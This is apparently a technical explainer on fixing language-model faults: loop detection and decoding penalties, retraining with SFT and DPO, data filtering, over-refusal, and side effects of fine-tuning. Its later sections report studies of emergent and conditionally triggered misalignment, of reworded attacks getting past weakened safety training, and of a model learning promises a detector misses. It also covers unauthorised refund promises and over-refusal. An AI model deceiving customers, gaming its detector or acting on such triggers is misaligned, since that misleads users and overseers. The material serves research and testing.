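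The presence penalty has such a limit because it is a fixed amount for any token that has appeared. In ten of the eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 left 77% to 100% of the test passages locked. The frequency penalty grows with the number of times a token has appeared, and no passages stayed locked when it counted over the whole text. But llama.cpp counts only the last 64 tokens by default, which caps the penalty, and most passages stayed locked with that setting. Counting over the whole text also penalises ordinary words that a long answer needs. In the structured-output tests, a whole-text frequency penalty of 0.1 reduced the share of requested items that Llama-3.1-8B produced from 66% to 43%.

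The DRY sampler, whose name stands for "don't repeat yourself", penalises repeated passages instead of repeated words. If the next token would extend a match of M tokens with earlier text, the default penalty is:

d = 0.8 × 1.75^(M − 2), for M of at least 2

A match of ten tokens gives a penalty of about 70, far more than enough to break a loop. But to protect formatting, DRY restarts its count after a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. If the longest stretch of a loop between such marks has g tokens, M cannot exceed g − 1. The penalty is then at most 4.3 for g = 6 and 13.1 for g = 8, however long the loop continues.

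Order records are full of these marks, so DRY may miss a loop such as a repeated line with an item, a status and a price. Chen and Wang tested this by inserting a colon after every g tokens of ordinary sentences. DRY left 61% of the locked passages locked at g = 6 and 0.2% at g = 8. With semicolons, which don't reset the count, it left none locked. All 199 loops that survived DRY when the models wrote freely had stretches of seven tokens or fewer.

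Their correction bases the penalty on how many times a sequence recurs instead of how long it is. If the same 24 tokens have already led to the same next token c times, the penalty is 0.8 × 3^(c − 2) once c reaches 2, regardless of punctuation. It is 0.8 at the second recurrence, 7.2 at the fourth and 21.6 at the fifth. A developer can use this count penalty alone or add it to DRY, which gives a combination called DRY-C. The table compares the options on 1,800 structured outputs from five models with up to 9 billion weights, and on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

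| Decoder settings | Outputs with a loop | Loops that reached the limit | MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 348 | 319 | 83.0% | 50.2% |
| With DRY | 167 | 150 | 68.8% | 38.8% |
| With DRY-C | 34 | 0 | 69.4% | 39.4% |
| With the count penalty alone | 92 | 1 | 83.2% | 49.2% |

DRY lowers accuracy because a derivation has to reuse its own expressions, and DRY starts penalizing repetition after very short matches. In one case, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a+5)(b+2) and then gave (a+5)(a+2) as its answer. A support assistant that has to copy an order number or an address could make the same kind of mistake. Chen and Wang note that DRY's developers measured almost no loss on an easier set of problems with a 70-billion-weight Llama model, so the loss in accuracy may be smaller for larger models.

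The count penalty avoids most of this harm because it ignores matches shorter than 24 tokens. It still interferes with longer passages that the model is supposed to repeat. In ten tasks, every record had to include the same note of more than 25 tokens. Qwen3-4B's average score was 37.8% with the recommended settings, 5.5% with the count penalty alone and zero with DRY or DRY-C. If the shop wants the same returns notice under each item in an order, its code should insert the notice after the model finishes.

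### Reasoning in circles with different words

All these penalties act on exact repetition, but a model can also repeat the same steps in different words. To study how this develops, Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by the model's internal activations. Before the text visibly looped through the same statements, the model was already cycling through the same few groups, although the sentences still differed. In this phase, the model often wrote words such as "But" and "Wait" as it began to reconsider a problem it could not solve.

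To detect it early, they trained a simple classifier that gives each sentence a score x for how much the model's activations resemble those in a loop. A running total S then accumulates the scores that exceed a normal level r:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

An alarm goes off when the total stays above a limit for several sentences. This keeps a single odd sentence from setting it off, while a steady drift still adds to the total. Across eight open models, the method caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the text began to repeat, an average of 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal outputs.

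Those rates come from test sets with about equal numbers of loops and normal outputs. For a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model, the method caught 74% of loops and raised false alarms on 24% of normal outputs. If 5% of 10,000 outputs loop, it would catch 370 of the 500 loops and interrupt 2,280 normal outputs, so only 14% of alarms would be correct. Ordinary support questions might cause fewer false alarms than long logic puzzles, but the alarm is still better used to start a slower check than to stop the output. Like other detectors that read activations, the method doesn't suit a rented model.

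### What loops do to a retry budget

Loops are expensive because they run to the token limit. Suppose 5% of the assistant's attempts loop, a normal attempt takes 800 tokens including its reasoning, and the limit is 16,000. If the detector waits for each attempt to finish, the average length is:

0.95 × 800 + 0.05 × 16,000 = 760 + 800 = 1,560 tokens

One attempt in twenty then produces more than half of all the text. If the system stops each loop at 1,500 tokens, the average is:

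0.95 × 800 + 0.05 × 1,500 = 760 + 75 = 835 tokens

At 10,000 attempts a day, stopping loops at 1,500 tokens saves about 7.3 million tokens daily. It also shortens the wait, since at 100 tokens per second a loop takes 15 seconds to reach 1,500 tokens and 160 seconds to reach the limit.

Here too, hard prompts do worse than the average suggests. If a prompt causes a loop in 90% of attempts and the system allows three attempts, the system will use about 39,000 tokens on average and still end in the fallback 73% of the time. Stopping each loop at 1,500 tokens reduces the average to about 3,900 tokens, but the customer is no more likely to get an answer.

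A retry can succeed only if something changes between attempts, and greedy decoding usually produces the same text each time. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, ran each prompt three times with greedy decoding and got identical outputs. Small numerical differences between runs can occasionally change the text, but not reliably enough for a developer to depend on them. Pipis and colleagues generated five greedy continuations with QwQ-32B and got two different versions.

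A retry with random sampling has a better chance of avoiding another loop if the first was bad luck. As with refund promises, though, the requests that reach later attempts tend to be the hard ones.

Re-asking can be worse than resampling if the new prompt includes the looped text. Chen and Wang found that copies already in the context make another copy more likely. They did not test retries, but an error message that quotes fifty copies would probably restart the loop.

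### What to try, in order

A system should first detect the loop while the model is still writing. A program can do this with little computation by counting each 30-token string in the output and stopping the model when any string has occurred 20 times. If a 50-token passage starts to repeat at token 500, the program will stop the model at about token 1,480. Looser limits catch loops sooner but produce more false alarms. When Pipis and colleagues looked for 10-token strings that occurred 10 times, the share of QwQ-32B's responses flagged as loops rose from 4% to 49%. Nearly all the extra cases they inspected were false alarms, such as an algebraic expression that a solution used repeatedly.

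Requiring the copies to be consecutive may allow an earlier stop. Chen and Wang counted a loop when a passage of at least four tokens occurred five times in a row and the copies covered at least 60 tokens. That test would catch the same 50-token loop at about token 750. They applied it to finished outputs, so the shop would have to check how often it interrupts good ones. If a provider hides the model's reasoning, the developer can't run either test on it and has to set a lower token limit instead.

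After stopping a loop, the system can backtrack to a point before the loop began. LoopGuard does this inside the cache, which stores a record of earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to process them again. It monitors the last 256 tokens for low variety, high compressibility and a run of very confident predictions. When at least two of these signs appear and the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated part from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a small sample of the older text and some of the recent text that did not repeat.

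Xu and colleagues tested LoopGuard with greedy decoding on long prompts they designed to cause loops. On one set, which asked for data in a strict format, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B looped in every run without LoopGuard and in 1.3% and 1.7% of runs with it. On another set, which asked the model to draft, correct and expand a text repeatedly, the rates fell from about 94% to under 3%. But LoopGuard typically had to intervene three to five times per output. The researchers counted a run as a loop only if it came within 20 tokens of the 2,500-token limit, and they did not report whether the shorter outputs were correct. They add that LoopGuard may miss loops that repeat an idea in different words.

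Cutting an output back to before a loop and continuing from there often fails if nothing else changes. Pipis and colleagues cut one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's outputs just before its final loop and had the model continue with greedy decoding. It looped again in all five attempts. The continuation therefore needs different sampling, such as a higher temperature, no top-p or a repetition penalty that grows. Using these settings only after a loop avoids reducing the accuracy of ordinary replies.

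In the same test, the researchers sampled 50 continuations from the cut text at each of two temperatures, and GPT-5 judged whether each one contained a useful insight into the problem. One of OpenThinker3-1.5B's continuations did at temperature 0.7, and eight did at temperature 1. This was a single problem, but it suggests that random sampling can break the repetition without producing a useful insight.

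The system can then shorten the task. Loops often occur in structured output with many records. Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of structured outputs and in none of its prose. If the assistant gets stuck while listing a customer's forty orders, the application could ask for five at a time. The application should calculate refund totals in ordinary code, since long calculations cause most of the repeated-digit loops.

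If the model still loops, the system should switch to a stronger one. Given the same truncated text, QwQ-32B avoided the loop in all five greedy continuations, and 34 of its 50 sampled continuations at temperature 0.7 contained a useful insight. A second model can also be the fallback when a company rents its models and can't control the cache or the penalties. The second model should start from the original request so that its context isn't full of repetition.

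Retraining comes last because it takes the longest, but it is the only one of these steps that can correct the errors in learning. The map experiments suggest removing training examples that contain loops and adding examples that try something new after a failure. When walks with loops made up only 0.1% of the training data, the model became almost certain to continue a loop once it was in one. When the training walks were less likely to return to a branch they had already tried, greedy decoding solved every map without revisiting a branch. The kind of training also matters, because Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had a light round of reinforcement learning, looped 45% of the time, about as often as the version without it (43%). For full-sized models, Pipis and colleagues propose adding short hints to the teacher's examples at the points that are hardest for the student to predict, but they have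 not yet tested this.

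## Retraining on different data

Deleting training examples that contain loops is one case of a procedure that developers can use against any unwanted behaviour. They find where the model learned the behaviour, decide which part of training to change, build the new data and train the model on it. They then test the resulting model for the behaviour and for side effects.

### Finding where the model learned the behaviour

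Models go through several stages of training, and developers usually save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, after each one. Developers can find which stage introduced a bad behaviour by giving every checkpoint the same prompts with the same sampling settings and counting each one's bad replies.

| When the bad replies become common | Likely source | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of pretraining | Documents in the pretraining data | The documents, or a later stage that can override them |
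| After SFT | Example answers | The examples |
| After preference training | The pairs, or whoever ranked them | The pairs |
| During reinforcement learning | The reward | The reward |
| Only under one set of standing instructions | Those instructions, or training that used them | The instructions first |

Suppose the shop fine-tuned its assistant on old chats by human agents, and refund promises then rose from 0.5% to 5% of replies. This happened because the agents checked approvals on a separate screen, so the chats contain their promises but not the approvals, and a model can't learn from them to distinguish approved refunds from unapproved ones. Adding the order record to each example removes the cause, whereas deleting every chat about refunds would also delete the correct promises.

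A company that rents a model can't test the model's earlier checkpoints, but it can compare replies with and without its own instructions, and before and after any fine-tuning it paid for.

### Four changes and how they work

During pretraining, training on a document adjusts the weights to make its text more probable. If the developer removes the document beforehand, that adjustment doesn't happen. Removing documents works best for knowledge that only a small share of them contain. A habit such as promising things to angry people can come from many kinds of text, so no short list of documents accounts for it.

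SFT makes example answers more probable. For a prompt x and an example answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training run lowers this loss:

L_SFT = −Σₜ ln P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each token of the example. The examples can be the model's own answers that passed a check, or bad answers that someone has corrected. Accepted answers to easy prompts take little work to collect, but on the shop's hard prompts most accepted answers are promises the check missed, so people have to label or correct the answers to those prompts. Correcting bad answers may also work better than discarding them. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) found in *GR-SAP* that rewriting a model's unsafe answers and training on the new versions made it safer than leaving those cases out.

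SFT never shows the model what to avoid. A refund promise becomes less probable only because other answers become more probable. Preference pairs include the bad answer. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this loss for a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻:

L_DPO = −ln σ(β × [ln(P_new(y⁺|x) / P_old(y⁺|x)) − ln(P_new(y⁻|x) / P_old(y⁻|x))])

Here σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. P_old is the model before this training and P_new is the model being trained. The first logarithm measures how much more probable the better answer has become, and the second does the same for the worse answer. The loss falls as the first minus the second grows. At the start both logarithms are zero, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the better answer's probability and cuts the worse answer's to an eighth, the difference is ln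 16, or 2.77, and with β = 0.1 the loss is 0.56.

DPO's formula comes from the same target as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For that target, an answer's reward equals β ln(Q*/P) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Subtracting one answer's reward from another's cancels that term, so DPO needs no separate reward model during training.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' probabilities, so it also falls when both answers become less probable, provided the worse one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the pair, so the developer should read the new model's outputs as well as watch the loss. The two answers should differ as little as possible apart from the fault. If every rejected answer is long and every preferred one is short, the model may simply learn to be brief. FTPO, a related method, narrows the comparison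 to the single token where an unwanted phrase begins.

Many developers use a reward model to choose the better answer in each training pair, so its errors enter the training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, tested five reward models on training answers before and after reformatting. Training on the reformatted answers usually made models safer, but the reward models often scored those answers lower than the originals.

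In reinforcement learning, small biases in the score can have large effects. Suppose a reward for warmth scores refund promises 0.1 higher on average than other replies. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of a promise by e^(0.1/β). With β = 0.05, the odds increase by a factor of 7.4, which would raise the rate of promises from 5% to 28%.

The developer can remove the biased part of the reward or add a penalty for promises. Removing the biased part stops the growth in promises, but may not reverse what the model has already learned unless training restarts from an earlier checkpoint. A penalty needs a scorer that recognises promises, and if the scorer is the existing detector, the model may learn to make promises that the detector misses.

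### One refund request as training data

The table shows two training records made from one complaint. The customer writes the same message in both: "My parcel came two weeks late. I want my money back." Only the order record in the prompt differs.

| Part of the record | Unapproved refund | Approved refund (near-miss) |
|---|---|---|
| Order record | Delivered 14 days late; no refund approved | Delivered 14 days late; $40 refund approved |
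| SFT answer, also the better answer in the pair | "I'm sorry your parcel was so late. The returns team will review your request and email you." | "I'm sorry your parcel was so late. The returns team has approved your refund of $40." |
| Worse answer in the pair | "I'm sorry your parcel was so late. The full amount is on its way to your card." | "I'm sorry your parcel was so late. The returns team will review your request and email you." |

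The reply about a review is the better answer in one column and the worse answer in the other, so a model that always defers to the returns team, or always promises money, would get half the records wrong. A model has to use the order record to do well in both columns.

Most of the records should come from the hard prompts, where nearly all the unauthorised promises occur. The developer should also put each customer's conversations entirely in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the test set will include near-copies of the training data, and the new model will look better than it is.

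### The goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the most detailed public account of a developer tracing a model's habit to its source. The company's models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, a harmless habit. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in tone. A safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked colleagues to include them in the investigation into these complaints. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

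The habit grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and this time the analysis found it concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's instructions called for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it.

The instructions explained part of this, but the increase from one model to the next suggested that training was amplifying it. OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. Using the same task matters because some tasks might attract both playful writing and high scores. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it scored the outputs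 with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the creatures also appeared without them. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It concluded that the style had transferred from one to the other. Reuse of outputs could spread it further:

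- The reward favoured playful answers, and some of these contained creature words.
- The model wrote more answers with creature words during training.
- Some of the model's answers became SFT data.
- SFT made the words more probable everywhere, including in the next round of answers.

A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a filter that deleted every example mentioning an animal would have removed good data.

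OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered training data that contained the words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex. OpenAI then added an instruction against the habit to Codex's prompt. A prompt instruction takes effect immediately, while the other changes help only models trained afterwards.

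The post gives good evidence about what caused the mentions, but almost none about how well the fix worked. It reports no rate for a model trained with the corrected reward and filtered data, or for Codex with and without the instruction. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, but OpenAI attributes that to withdrawing the personality. They rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had the personality. The post also doesn't show how much of the spread came from reinforcement learning and how much from the SFT data.

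### What filtering the pretraining data achieves

Researchers have measured pretraining filters more thoroughly, mainly as a way to keep dangerous knowledge out of models whose weights anyone can download. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two keywords from a list, and a classifier then selected which of those to remove. This took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version removed everything flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

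The filtered models did about as well as guessing on biothreat questions in a format that kept them from comparing the possible answers, and they lost nothing measurable on general tests. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the added safeguards but not the effects of filtering.

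Filtering the pretraining data did not stop the models from using dangerous information that appeared in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also cite studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick into harmful answers. They suggest that filtering works better for precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, than for general tendencies, which a model can show without special knowledge. Promising refunds is a general tendency, so by their reasoning data filtering would be less suited to preventing it.

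Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later tested finer filters on models of up to 1.8 billion weights, removing medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for harmful knowledge. Removing whole documents left the largest model as weak at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. Hiding only the medical tokens inside documents left it as weak as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth. When both methods weakened medical ability equally, filtering tokens also harmed the model's ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

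Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made a set of medical documents less probable. They then counted how many tokens of medical text it took to bring each model to the unfiltered model's level of prediction. With about a billion weights, the results were:

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
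|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The first row appears to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering withstood 305 million tokens of retraining, but the two results come from different measures, models, filters and subjects. Predicting medical text about as well as an unfiltered model may require little more than its vocabulary and style, while answering specialist questions requires facts. On medical questions, Glarou and Jaggi found that suppression's advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of their longest attacks. How durable a filter seems therefore depends heavily on the test.

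For tendencies, adding good examples may work better than removing bad ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on different mixtures of text about AI systems. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers or users would want. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any SFT or preference training.

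| Pretraining data | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% of synthetic text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

After identical SFT and DPO, and with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with added documents still chose the misaligned action in 9% of the scenarios those documents covered, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The models chose between two written options, which is easier to control than behaviour in a long conversation, so the size of the effect in real use is uncertain. Each run took about 20,000 H100 hours, although adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. A shop would apply the same lesson in fine-tuning by including many good replies to angry customers.

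### Over-refusal

A model trained to refuse one kind of request may also refuse others. Rathi and Radford trained their medical-filtered models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model pretrained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The model pretrained with medical tokens hidden refused health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The same refusal training can therefore affect different requests, depending on what the model learned before.

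The shop could test for this by running the old and new models on requests that they should answer but that resemble ones they should decline, and comparing how often each model declines. It would use questions from customers with approved refunds, along with ordinary questions about sizes and opening hours. It should count evasive replies as well as open refusals. For example, "The returns team will review your request" is a failure if the team approved the refund yesterday, even though it sounds helpful.

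### Lost safety training and replay

Fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when the new data is harmless. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 on four harmless datasets and measured how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful questions, both when they were worded plainly and when they were reworded to get past its safety training.

| Fine-tuning data | Plain questions | Reworded questions |
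|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 36.7% |
| Singapore culture | 4.1% | 29.0% |
| Science and engineering | 3.7% | 57.3% |
| Python programming | 4.3% | 73.4% |
| Medical advice | 15.3% | 95.8% |

The subject was only part of the cause. Putting the medical answers into a clear list format reduced the last figure to 70.3%, and removing the instructions to play a doctor as well reduced it to 45.7%. The culture data already had that format, and many of its answers contained phrases such as "as an AI", which may have reinforced the identity the model learned in earlier training.

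A common remedy is replay, which mixes some of the original safety data into the new training set. Most developers never publish that data, so Fang and colleagues had each model produce a substitute. They prompted it to write safety-related requests, discarded duplicates and irrelevant ones, and collected its answers to the rest. A guard model then flagged the unsafe answers, which the researchers replaced with safe ones. Safety examples made up a tenth of the new training set. Half came from the corrected answers and half from those that were already safe, as far as the supply allowed.

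The tests covered four models on five tasks, including mathematics and medical questions. The table gives the average share of harmful answers after fine-tuning.

| Safety data in the mix | OLMo2 | Llama3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| Aegis, a public dataset | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| BeaverTails, a public dataset | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
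| Data from the model itself (GR-SAP) | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

The original safety data was available only for OLMo2, where it gave 0.60%, so the substitute did at least as well. The BeaverTails row shows that adding a dataset described as safety data can make a model much worse. Accuracy on the new tasks usually changed by less than one percentage point, but Mistral fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on one language task.

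To test for this side effect, the shop should run the same harmful requests before and after training, both in plain form and reworded as attacks. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the success rate of the attacks doubled after training on the Python data, but a test with only plain requests would have shown no damage.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on one narrow fault could change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave dangerous medical advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on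 eight questions that Betley's team had selected for showing interesting behaviour, but 6% were on 48 questions fixed in advance.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance can cause misalignment in other subjects, as training on faulty code can. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. One explanation is that training fits bad answers most easily by changing the assistant's general character, which then affects its answers in other subjects.

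Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models, training each open model twice on flawed code and twice on secure code. GPT-4o showed the effect, but only two of the open models showed it in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), alignment fell in all four models tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion weights. The results of both studies fit a pattern in which large models are more susceptible.

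Stopping training early may prevent misalignment. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, models learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task after 8 of 40 steps, with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, an early checkpoint kept at least 90% of the task performance and avoided misalignment on their test.

That test used standard prompts, however, which can miss the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% flawed code and 80% good conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned. This rose to 22.3% when the instructions told the model to format its answer as a piece of Python text, which resembled the training data. Models could still react to such cues after further training on 10,000 good conversations.

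The shop's risk comes mainly from bad answers that remain in its training data, such as old chats in which agents misled customers. To test for the effect, it should ask the new model questions unrelated to shopping, some on their own and some in the format of the training examples, with an order record and a returns policy. Human readers should check the answers for deception and hostility as well as refund promises.

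### Traits in data that looks clean

Developers often have a model write training examples and then filter out the bad ones. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that filtering may not stop the model's traits from passing to a model trained on those examples. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than it had before fine-tuning. They called this subliminal learning because the preference had passed through data that never mentioned it.

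If the shop trained a new assistant on the old one's replies, it could pass on the old assistant's eagerness to please even after deleting every refund promise, because the remaining replies might still carry a statistical trace of it. These experiments did not test that case, and the effect is easily disrupted.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with open models and varied the rank of LoRA, which sets how many weights the method adds. The effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the instructions. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving model mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training. Without any instructions, it mentioned them in at most 13.1%, compared with a baseline of 8.9%.

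Their title may be too strong. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's service. Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI does not explain how that service trains models, but *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes it as changing all the weights. If that description is right, LoRA cannot fully explain the effect.

A filter on the data can't test for this, because the data has already passed it. The shop should train two trial models with the same settings and the same customer messages, one on filtered replies from the old assistant and one on replies written by people. If the first model makes more refund promises under the exact instructions used in production, the developer should not use the old assistant's replies.

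### Checks before release

The developer should measure the base rate again on the new model's replies with the guardrail off. The developer should also measure it separately on hard prompts, because a random sample of 2,000 requests contains only about 100 of them.

Detecting a rare but serious side effect requires testing more answers than a developer might expect. If none of 300 answers is hostile, the true rate is probably below 1%, but a model that gives 10,000 replies a day could still produce almost 100 hostile ones daily.

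Comparing the new model with the old one shows that something changed, but not whether the new data caused it, because any fine-tuning can weaken alignment somewhat. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore trained matching models on secure code. The shop could likewise train a second model with the same settings on the same number of ordinary replies. If both models become easier to trick, replay is a more promising remedy than rewriting the refund examples.

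Retraining can succeed once and fail when repeated. In the same study, Llama-3.1-70B showed significant misalignment in one of two runs that differed only in their random seed. The developer should therefore test the exact weights to be deployed, repeat every check after each new run, and keep the old weights so that the shop can return to them if complaints rise.

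## Experiments that compare filtering with retraining

Few experiments compare a filtered system with a retrained model on the same fault. One of the most complete is on stock phrases. These do little harm, but a program can detect them exactly, so detection errors don't affect the comparison.

### Stock phrases

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) set out to stop models from overusing phrases that mark text as machine-written. To find these phrases, they had each model write 2,000 responses to creative-writing prompts and compared how often each word or phrase appeared in the responses and in human writing. In stories by Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,500 times as often as in human text. They then built lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 banned patterns.

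A decoder could forbid the first token of each phrase, but this blocks far too much. If the model writes "catatonic" as "cat" plus "atonic", forbidding "cat" also forbids every other word that starts with that token. The Antislop sampler waits until the whole phrase has appeared, then backtracks to its first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again from the plausible candidates. If the same token wins again, the sampler lets the phrase pass and ignores it at that position from then on. The size of the reduction depends on a ban strength s between 0 and 1:

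new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

Suppose the list bans "tapestry" and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. In an example from the paper's appendix, the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "mural", 0.0005. At strength s = 0.2, the probability of "tapestry" drops to 0.0099. The sampler keeps only candidates with at least a tenth of the most likely candidate's probability. "Mural" has about a twentieth, so the sampler chooses "tapestry" again and allows it. At s = 0.5, "tapestry" would drop to 0.0000099, less than a tenth of the probability of "mural", and the essay could not use the word. In tests, a strength of 0.4 removed about 90% of the listed phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt explicitly asked for them.

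Each return to an earlier token also produces a training record, which holds the text so far, the rejected token and the plausible alternatives. If a story begins "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) trains the model on these records. For an alternative c and the rejected token r, it compares their raw scores y:

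Δ = y(c) − y(r)

loss for c = ln(1 + e^(m − Δ)), as long as Δ is below the margin m

With the default margin of 2, the loss is 2.13 when the two scores are equal and 1.31 when the alternative leads by 1. Once the alternative leads by 2, it no longer contributes to the loss, so training stops pushing the scores apart. Two other terms limit the side effects. One keeps the scores for the rest of the vocabulary close to their original values, and the other pulls the competing tokens' scores back only after they have moved a little.

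The main experiment compared the sampler, FTPO, DPO and first-token banning on Gemma-3-12B. FTPO and DPO trained on the same records, although DPO could use only one alternative from each. Training stopped when the model preferred the alternatives in 85% of cases. Each version then wrote stories for 1,000 prompts that were not in the training data, and GPT-5 scored the writing.

The sampler removed every listed phrase, and its stories scored slightly higher than the original model's. First-token banning reduced the quality score to 28 with the longest list. The table gives the results for the two training methods. It also includes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 judged stories of about 30,000 tokens, and a measure of vocabulary diversity.

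| Version of Gemma-3-12B | Listed phrases removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 4,000 patterns | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 4,000 patterns | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
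| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

With FTPO, writing quality never fell more than 1% below the original. DPO lowered these scores by 4.8 to 13.2 points, although the researchers give the loss in their text as 6 to 15 points.

The sampler's disadvantage is speed. It cut tokens generated per second by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000, so each delivered token took roughly 3 to 25 times as much computation. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures. Their software generated text in chunks and looked for phrases only after each chunk, and a list of 8,000 patterns is longer than most products need. A retrained model avoids this slowdown because it no longer has to backtrack.

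But the appendices show that training can easily go too far. When the researchers raised the margin from 2 to 16, which in effect switched off the stopping rule, FTPO removed 98% of the listed phrases, but the quality score fell from 67.8 to 19.6 and the output collapsed into repeated single words. Without the limit on the competing tokens' scores, FTPO removed 95% of the phrases and the quality score was 39.7. Making that limit eight times stronger preserved quality, but FTPO then removed only 56% of the phrases.

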